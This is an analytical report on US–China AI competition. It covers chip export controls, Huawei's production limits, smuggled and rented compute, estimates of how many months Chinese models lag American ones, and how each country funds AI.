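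The Chinese government has also been wary of this offer, so the number of chips China gets legally now depends on Beijing as well as Washington. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reports that for a period after the American decision, Beijing had not approved any H200 imports. Officials reportedly told laboratories to run their models on Chinese chips while the government considered allowing H200s for advanced research.

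### Huawei's shortage of memory

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, and memory limits how many it can make. A processor is only as fast as its supply of data, so leading AI chips have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with memory from several sources:

| Chips | Model | Memory |
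|---|---|---|
| 750,000 | Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, in place of HBM |
| 430,000 | Ascend 910C | Korean HBM from stockpiles and smuggling |
| 240,000 | Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM |

Only about a sixth of the chips would use Chinese HBM. Half would have no HBM, which makes them best suited to the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt, because that stage takes a lot of calculation but relatively little data movement. The exact mix is uncertain, but the total matches what Huawei reportedly expects.

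These 1.5 million chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each is much slower. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC. Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by linking more of them. One of its systems links 384 chips across 16 racks, whereas an Nvidia rack links 72.

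Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to still have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1 percent of Nvidia's compute if it had only Chinese HBM. Even if it also smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply, it would reach only about 11 percent. The forecast depends on China not having its own advanced chipmaking machines until after 2030. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made similar calculations and found that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output.

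### The data centre at Horinger

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia illustrates these limits. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's capacity from satellite images. AI chips give off far more heat than ordinary servers, so the number and type of cooling units on a building indicate how much power its computers can use. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably contain no powerful AI chips.

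Four buildings elsewhere on the campus have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Cottier and Bye inferred from signs such as the blur of moving fans that three were running by August 2026. They matched the opening dates with Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together, these chips are equivalent to an estimated 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

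Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Horinger uses about 11 percent of all the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026, so a Chinese site the size of Colossus 2 would need more 910Cs than Huawei had sold by then.

Compute at Horinger is also expensive. Epoch AI puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. A site with Colossus 2's compute per megawatt, built at the typical American cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, would cost about $37,000 per H100-equivalent. Horinger's next building, due in early 2028, would add 135 megawatts but only about 37,000 H100-equivalents. That is less compute per megawatt than the site has today, because the building is to use the slower Ascend 950. China's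 plentiful electricity cannot make up for its shortage of chips.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling may have supplied about a third of the compute in China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled compute is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based this estimate on two separate calculations, one of the chips leaving legal supply chains and one of the chips on sale in China.

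Epoch AI's estimate of chips leaving legal channels starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, a company called Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's checks of the company's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Neither case proves that every missing chip reached China, so Epoch AI reduces the alleged total. It then scales the total up to account for undetected smuggling, and this step has the largest effect on the result. The known volume is multiplied by only 1.25 if investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling, but by 10 if they detect 10 percent. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, based partly on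 comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch AI bases one estimate on chips on sale in China. It multiplies the likely number of dealers by the volume each handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. Reporters could find these dealers because selling the chips is legal inside China. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 530,000 for the estimate based on diverted chips. It is reassuring that the two roughly agree, although both rely on press reports and may share some errors.

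Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz concludes that the difference is probably due to smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a higher estimate in *No Red Flags*, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At Colossus 2's compute per watt, this would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, though the figure would be lower for older chips.

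China had nearly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, or about 9 percent of the world's total. Without smuggled chips its share was just over 5 percent, so Epoch AI's count by owner appears to leave them out. China's total was only slightly larger than what OpenAI alone used. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. On these figures, even if China had pooled all of its compute and left none for other uses, it would have had one developer of about OpenAI's size.

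### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. American controls covered the export of chips but, with some exceptions, allowed customers in China to use them over the internet. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's compute by more than 60 percent. This figure shows what is possible and is not based on a count of contracts. Pilz and Khan's ratios imply about 40 percent. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

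Few people outside the cloud companies know who rents which chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how Chinese customers use American compute unless cloud companies have to verify and report their customers' identities. Such a rule would be useful even to a government that did not want to stop Chinese customers from renting compute.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting chips overseas. Congress is considering further measures, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would restrict Chinese access to American cloud compute, and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking tools. If overseas rental shrinks, the count by user will move closer to the count by location, and the American advantage will grow even if the chips stay where they are.

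### Arguments over the controls

Supporters of export controls can cite Huawei's small output and China's falling share of world compute, though the falling share also reflects much higher spending by American companies. Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, compared with $650 billion by four American companies in 2026 alone. Given that gap, Chinese developers would have less compute than American ones even without controls. China's shortage of advanced memory and chipmaking machines is easier to attribute to the controls, because spending more would not get around the restrictions on foreign suppliers.

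People have disagreed since January about whether to allow H200 sales to China. IFP opposes them, arguing that Chinese labs could use H200s to build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50 percent more money, part of which the Chinese state would probably pay. IFP also argues that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American customers. H200s require the same scarce memory, packaging and factory time as newer chips, and some buyers have offered twice the normal price for these inputs. If IFP is right, each sale reduces American compute as well as increasing China's.

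Beijing restricts imports to protect its own chip industry, so it is unlikely to abandon that industry because more foreign chips are on offer. It restricted the H20 after Washington allowed its sale, and according to Perry World House it has told chip factories to buy half of their tools from Chinese makers. This counts against the argument that selling better chips to Chinese companies would give them less reason to develop their own.

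The case against the controls is stronger on enforcement. ChinaTalk, which supports the controls, lists repeated failures. The December 2024 limits on memory leaked that July, and Chinese firms stockpiled several years' supply. Officials also took months to act on the H20 after warnings. Tighter rules can also increase smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the H20 restriction made smuggling more profitable. A shortage of chips also gives Chinese developers a reason to find more efficient methods.

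CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* accepts that controls may gain the United States time but argues that it should put more effort into education, research infrastructure and attracting talent. Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, likewise urges Congress to do more than control chips. Neither requires dropping the controls. How much time the controls gain depends on how closely Chinese developers can follow American models with the compute they have.

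## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

Since 2023 the best Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the best American ones, according to Epoch AI, and most estimates from 2026 lie between four and eight months. That year some commentators said the American lead was gone and others said it was growing, partly because they were measuring different things.

### Months, points and preferences

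Capability lag is the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching the same level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two kinds. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which is a forecast and much less certain. Estimates in months usually refer to the backward-looking lag.

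Measuring even the backward-looking lag takes some judgement, because developers release models only every few months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November. The lag is eight months if measured from GPT-5 and five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro. Interpolating linearly between their scores gives about seven months.

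When the frontier moves quickly, a follower can be only a few months behind and still have much weaker models. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

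User preference is a third measure. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index used these votes to compare American and Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, or 2.7 percent. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, a gap of more than 300. The press typically presented the 2026 result as near parity, as in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

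The figure of 2.7 percent means little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the same gap would be more than 8 percent. The difference in points, D, is more informative, since it gives the share of votes that the better model should win:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model that leads another by 39 points on Arena gets 56 percent of the votes between them, and one that leads by 300 points gets 85 percent. Users therefore came to see the best Chinese and American models as nearly equal. But people mostly ask Arena's models ordinary questions, and when both answers are good, the vote may depend on style, so two models can have similar Arena scores even if one is much better at difficult work.

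### CAISI's estimate of eight months

The most detailed public measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department that evaluates Chinese models under the White House's AI Action Plan. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about 8 months behind the frontier.

CAISI adapted its method from item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. The probability that model i solves task j is:

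p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

θ_i is the model's capability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50 percent chance of solving the task. If its capability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73 percent, and if it is two units higher, 88 percent. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then plotted capability against release date and drew a trend line for each country's frontier models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines.

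DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's published scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so the 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 13. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

The overall score hides large differences between domains:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
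|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

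V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but solved only about half as many hacking challenges. CAISI had seen similar differences in September 2025, when it found that DeepSeek V3.1 was furthest behind in software engineering and cybersecurity. In CAISI's November tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93 percent on one mathematics competition, against 92 percent for GPT-5, but only 40 percent on a set of hacking tasks, against 74 percent for GPT-5.

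DeepSeek's own figures are more favourable. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Even so, DeepSeek put the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months" in its technical paper, which CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations) quotes. On CAISI's benchmarks, V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

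Part of the difference comes from tests that are not public. CAISI built PortBench itself and had not published a detailed description of it, and the ARC Prize Foundation does not release the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 to the general public. Hidden questions are used because developers cannot easily train their models on them, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions are fair. CAISI is also not neutral. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates".

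CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in its set-up. The gap is about as large on the abstract puzzles and the hacking challenges, which come from other organisations, so the result doesn't depend on PortBench alone. However, CAISI had to estimate V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the challenges. Eight months is a credible average over the five domains, but there is almost no lag in mathematics and probably a longer one in hacking.

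CAISI found that Chinese models lagged by eight months, only slightly more than the long-run average. This is weak evidence that they were losing ground, although The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented it as a sign that they were.

### Epoch AI's index and British cyber tests

Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14, over a period when every frontier model was American. Like CAISI, Epoch AI uses item response theory, but it adds a value for how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The agreement between their estimates is reassuring, though it would be more so if their methods were unrelated.

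In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The paper doesn't compare countries, but the two open-weight models it covers in detail, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese, and nearly all the closed models it compares them with are American.

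The lower end of that range comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. The upper end comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier.

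UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. Still, a longer lag on long tasks fits CAISI's finding that Chinese models are furthest behind in work that takes many steps. UK AISI also warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the sudden gains in hacking ability from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. An open-weight model that matches February's frontier in June has a lag of four months, however far the frontier moved in April.

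### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model so far. In the results Moonshot published on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came first in Arena's ranking for building web pages, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were only weeks old.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared America's "commanding lead" gone, based mainly on the Arena rankings. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the lag had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Moonshot was more cautious, saying that Kimi K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

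The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, rejected the claim that China had caught up and estimated that it was at least four months behind, most likely six. He pointed out that Moonshot had run every Kimi K3 benchmark at maximum effort, which typically uses far more tokens than American models do in similar tests. A preliminary score also put Kimi K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, so its release did not indicate a sudden acceleration. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to the benchmarks at some cost to its other abilities. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but Moonshot's choice of tests is at least consistent with his suspicion: 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

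The measured lag depends heavily on the index. On the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Agent tasks and short programming problems, on which Chinese models had improved quickly, made up 58 percent of the first index. The second covered a broader range of tasks and accounted for each benchmark's difficulty. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

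The projected lag was even longer. Assuming Chinese models kept improving at their usual pace, scaling01 projected that they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The 90 percent range for this lag was about 9 to 14 months.

A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One part used ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but the leading American models did significantly better. They gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never gained full control.

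The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had done so in six and seven.

These results refute the broad claim that America's lead had vanished, at least in hacking, but they do not show how many months China lags. The institutes called them preliminary and based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so they compared Kimi K3 with what American laboratories can build rather than what they sell. Hacking may also be an unusually weak area for Kimi K3, which did much better in ordinary programming.

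### Estimates since the summer

Reports of a shrinking gap continued for a while. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the performance gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. The Chinese state owns China Daily, and these percentages have the same weakness as Stanford's.

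Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index on 8 December. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been 4 points in January.

Part of that change comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to private questions and complex agent tasks, so January's 4 points and December's 18 are not on the same scale. New releases also widened the gap, from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

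Some news reports in late November, including Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), warned of a nine-month lag. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) traces this conditional forecast to an internal October estimate by DeepSeek researchers. They thought they were 3 to 6 months behind and that the lag could grow to 9 months if American companies completely cut off distillation.

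Chinese developers already show signs of slowing down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and may not release it until 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

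A rough projection also puts Chinese developers more than nine months behind the newest American model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2. That model scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, while Kimi K3's preliminary score was 155.5. Moonshot's models improve by 13.8 points a year and Z.ai's by 16.2, according to scaling01's estimates. At either rate, a Chinese developer starting from Kimi K3 would reach 174 between September and November 2027, 10 to 12 months after Anthropic did.

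| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, its own assessment | 3 to 6 |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
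| thezvi | Kimi K3, personal judgement | 6 |
| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | Their own models | 3 to 6, or 9 without distillation |

### The lag that compute alone would predict

All of these lags are much shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. If the leader's compute grows k-fold a year and the follower has 1/r of it today, the leader had the follower's amount T years ago, where k^T = r, so:

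T = ln r ÷ ln k

If k is 4.5, which is within the range of estimates for training compute, a tenfold deficit gives a T of 2.303 ÷ 1.504 = 1.53 years, or about 18 months. Uncertainty in the compute ratio matters more than uncertainty in k. Pilz and Khan's interval for the ratio, 6 to 18, gives a lag of 14 to 23 months.

This lag measures how long ago American developers had the compute that Chinese developers have now, so it depends only on how fast American developers' compute has grown. How long Chinese developers will take to reach the Americans' present compute depends on their own growth. If their compute grew threefold a year, they would need ln 10 ÷ ln 3 years, or about 25 months, to make up the tenfold difference.

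The formula can also convert a lag into a compute ratio. With k at 4.5, a lag of seven months implies a ratio of 4.5^(7/12), or about 2.4. Chinese developers therefore perform as if they had about 40 percent of the American developers' compute, although they have about 10 percent. Some combination of causes must explain the remaining factor of four. That factor would be about six if the lag were four months and about three if it were nine.

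The discrepancy is even larger for single training runs. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. OpenAI had used five times as much for GPT-4, released in March 2023. By the size of its training run, Kimi K2 Thinking was more than two and a half years behind. Yet it scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, and came out less than seven months after the first American model to score above 145.

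Several explanations would mean that Chinese developers really do achieve more than their compute suggests. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the sources of Chinese capability into homegrown ones and ones that come from the United States. Both kinds are among the candidates:

- Better methods help followers as well as leaders.
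- Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently, or devote more of them to training and fewer to serving users.
- Followers can skip experiments that failed for the leader.
- Chinese developers may distil American models.
- Knowledge may also arrive with researchers who return from abroad, through espionage, or in training tasks that Chinese developers buy from American suppliers.
- American models may help Chinese staff do their research faster.
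- Chinese developers may have more smuggled or rented chips than outsiders estimate.

Other explanations would mean that the true lag is longer than it looks:

- Developers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which then overstate their general ability.
- Attention goes to whichever Chinese laboratory has just done best, and some of those successes may be luck.
- American laboratories may test their models for longer before release, or hold back the strongest ones. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

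## How the United States and China pay for AI

Companies pay for most frontier AI in both the United States and China, and Chinese companies have less compute partly because they spend less. The US government mainly funds research, buys AI systems and makes it easier for companies to build. The Chinese government does all this too, but it also invests heavily through thousands of public funds, state-owned companies and banks. It favours chips and servers over the laboratories that train models.

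### Channels of state money

News reports use the word "investment" for grants, loans, share purchases and even the plans of private companies. These cost taxpayers very different amounts.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, puts US federal grants for AI at $5.05 billion in 2024. Almost 80 percent came from the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation, which means much of the money went to medical and basic research. Federal agencies also bought about $810 million of AI products and services that year, and the Defense Department accounted for 74 percent of this.

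Some governments buy computers and give researchers time on them. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a supercomputer for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, Solstice would have roughly a seventh of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Other governments subsidise private computing. In July 2025 Shanghai's city government announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of vouchers for companies to spend on compute. Cheaper electricity helps only a little, since halving its price would cut the yearly cost of a large American data centre by less than 4 percent.

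With equity, the state buys shares and may get its money back. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already promised the company. China more often invests through government guidance funds, which use public money to draw private money into industries the state favours. One, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion).

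Loan totals are the largest and least informative. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* reports that small Chinese technology firms owed banks 3.27 trillion yuan (about $450 billion) at the end of 2024. These loans cover all technology, not only AI, and the firms have to repay them. If state support lowered their interest rate by one percentage point, the subsidy would be about 33 billion yuan a year.

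Governments also announce investments that depend largely on money from others. President Trump presented the $500 billion Stargate project at the White House in January 2025, but private companies had promised to find the money. That March, China announced a $138 billion state venture fund. Leia Wang explains in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that the government fund itself has 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) and is supposed to attract the rest from regional and private investors over its lifetime.

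### Comparing American and Chinese investment

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. This ratio of 23 to 1 is the usual comparison. The figures cover venture capital and similar private deals for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude government funds, stock market listings and everything that large companies spend on their own data centres. If Alibaba or Google builds a data centre from its profits, for example, that spending does not appear in either country's total.

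Stanford HAI warns that the comparison probably understates Chinese spending, because guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. There is no matching figure for 2025, but if all of that money had arrived evenly over the last ten years of the period, it would come to about $18 billion a year. Adding this to China's total, and the 2024 figure of $5.9 billion in federal grants and purchases to the US total, lowers the ratio to between 9 and 10 to 1.

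State money matters even more over a longer period. From 2013 to 2025, private investment came to $757 billion in the United States and $132 billion in China, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. Including the guidance funds and about $20 billion of US federal spending lowers the ratio to about 2.5 to 1. Both adjusted ratios are rough because the periods do not match exactly and because state funds often invest alongside private ones, so the private figures may already include some state money.

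Capital expenditure is much larger than either. *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 report by the American research firm Rhodium Group, projects that Chinese capital expenditure on AI will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). It puts American data centre investment at around $800 billion. The Chinese figure is about 17 percent of the American one, within Rhodium's range of 15 to 20 percent for the whole build-out.

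Rhodium surveyed 13 firms: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the three state-owned telecom operators, the laboratories Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax, and four data centre companies. Its total apparently includes ByteDance, since Rhodium names ByteDance's plans as the largest source of growth in 2026. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by the Bank of Finland's research institute, cites an earlier Rhodium estimate that American spending in 2025 was about ten times China's. The two estimates probably count different things. Chinese spending in 2025 works out at about $68 billion, so at ten times that, American spending would have been $680 billion and would grow by only 18 percent in 2026.

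A dollar also buys less compute in China. At Huawei's Horinger site, an H100-equivalent cost a little more than twice as much as at a large American site. If Horinger were typical, China's $139 billion would buy as much compute as $65 billion in the United States, and the American advantage in spending, adjusted for price, would be about 12 to 1. That is close to the roughly tenfold American advantage in compute. Some Chinese buyers get cheaper chips than Huawei's, so the real spending ratio is probably lower.

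| What the comparison counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | $286 billion | $12 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Private and state investment, 2025 (rough) | $292 billion | $31 billion | 9.5 to 1 |
| Private investment, 2013–2025 | $757 billion | $132 billion | 5.7 to 1 |
| Private and state investment, long run (rough) | $778 billion | $316 billion | 2.5 to 1 |
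| Capital expenditure, 2026 | $800 billion | $139 billion | 5.8 to 1 |
| Capital expenditure at American compute prices, 2026 | $800 billion | $65 billion | 12 to 1 |

Adding these rows together would count some money twice, as both private investment and capital expenditure, because laboratories pay much of what they raise to cloud companies as rent. OpenAI alone has agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over five years from 2027.

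Other money could be missing from both counts. Epoch AI describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion in debt to finance more than one gigawatt of Google's AI chips for Anthropic. A separate company owns the chips, and Anthropic leases them. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they turn a large purchase into years of rent and keep most of the debt off the technology companies' balance sheets.

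Capital expenditure is the best single measure for comparing compute, because it is closest to what companies build. Private investment is a better measure of how much money young laboratories can raise, but it changes quickly. According to a summary on Huxiu of Rhodium's study, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. Although the second figure includes stock market listings, China's total private investment of $12.4 billion in 2025 is a poor guide to 2026.

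### Guidance funds and the Chinese data centre plan

China had 2,178 guidance funds by the end of 2024, with 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) of committed capital across all industries, meaning money that investors have promised but the funds may not yet have received or spent. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies the Chinese economy, traces the money to taxes, public land sales and contributions from state-owned partners.

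China's national funds rarely choose companies themselves. The 100 billion yuan venture fund, for example, puts money into three regional funds, which put it into smaller funds that private investors usually run. This brings in expertise and outside money, but Leia Wang argues that it makes investors impatient. A national fund may have 15 to 20 years to earn a return, while local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Many require a company to bring business to their area in return for investment. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals let the investor demand its money back with interest if the company misses a target, such as a deadline for listing its shares.

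*How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. According to Huxiu's summary of Rhodium, guidance funds and other government investors have provided 47 percent of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023, and banks, most of them state-owned, have provided another 14 percent. The government's direct share in AI cloud companies was about 30 percent, while private money dominated in models and applications.

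The sizes of the national funds follow the same pattern. The "Big Fund" for semiconductors has raised 687 billion yuan in three rounds since 2014, more than 11 times the size of the National AI Industry Investment Fund. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by the German think tank MERICS, also finds that semiconductors receive the heaviest state support. China depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, so the state has a strategic reason to fund domestic ones. Chips and servers are also easier to finance than laboratories, because a lender can seize equipment if the borrower defaults, while a laboratory's value lies mostly in researchers who can leave.

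China's plan for a national network of AI data centres became public in June 2026. Udinmwen (2026), in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*, reports that it would cost $295 billion and rely mostly on Chinese chips. That averages $59 billion a year over the plan's five years, or about 7 percent of American data centre investment in 2026.

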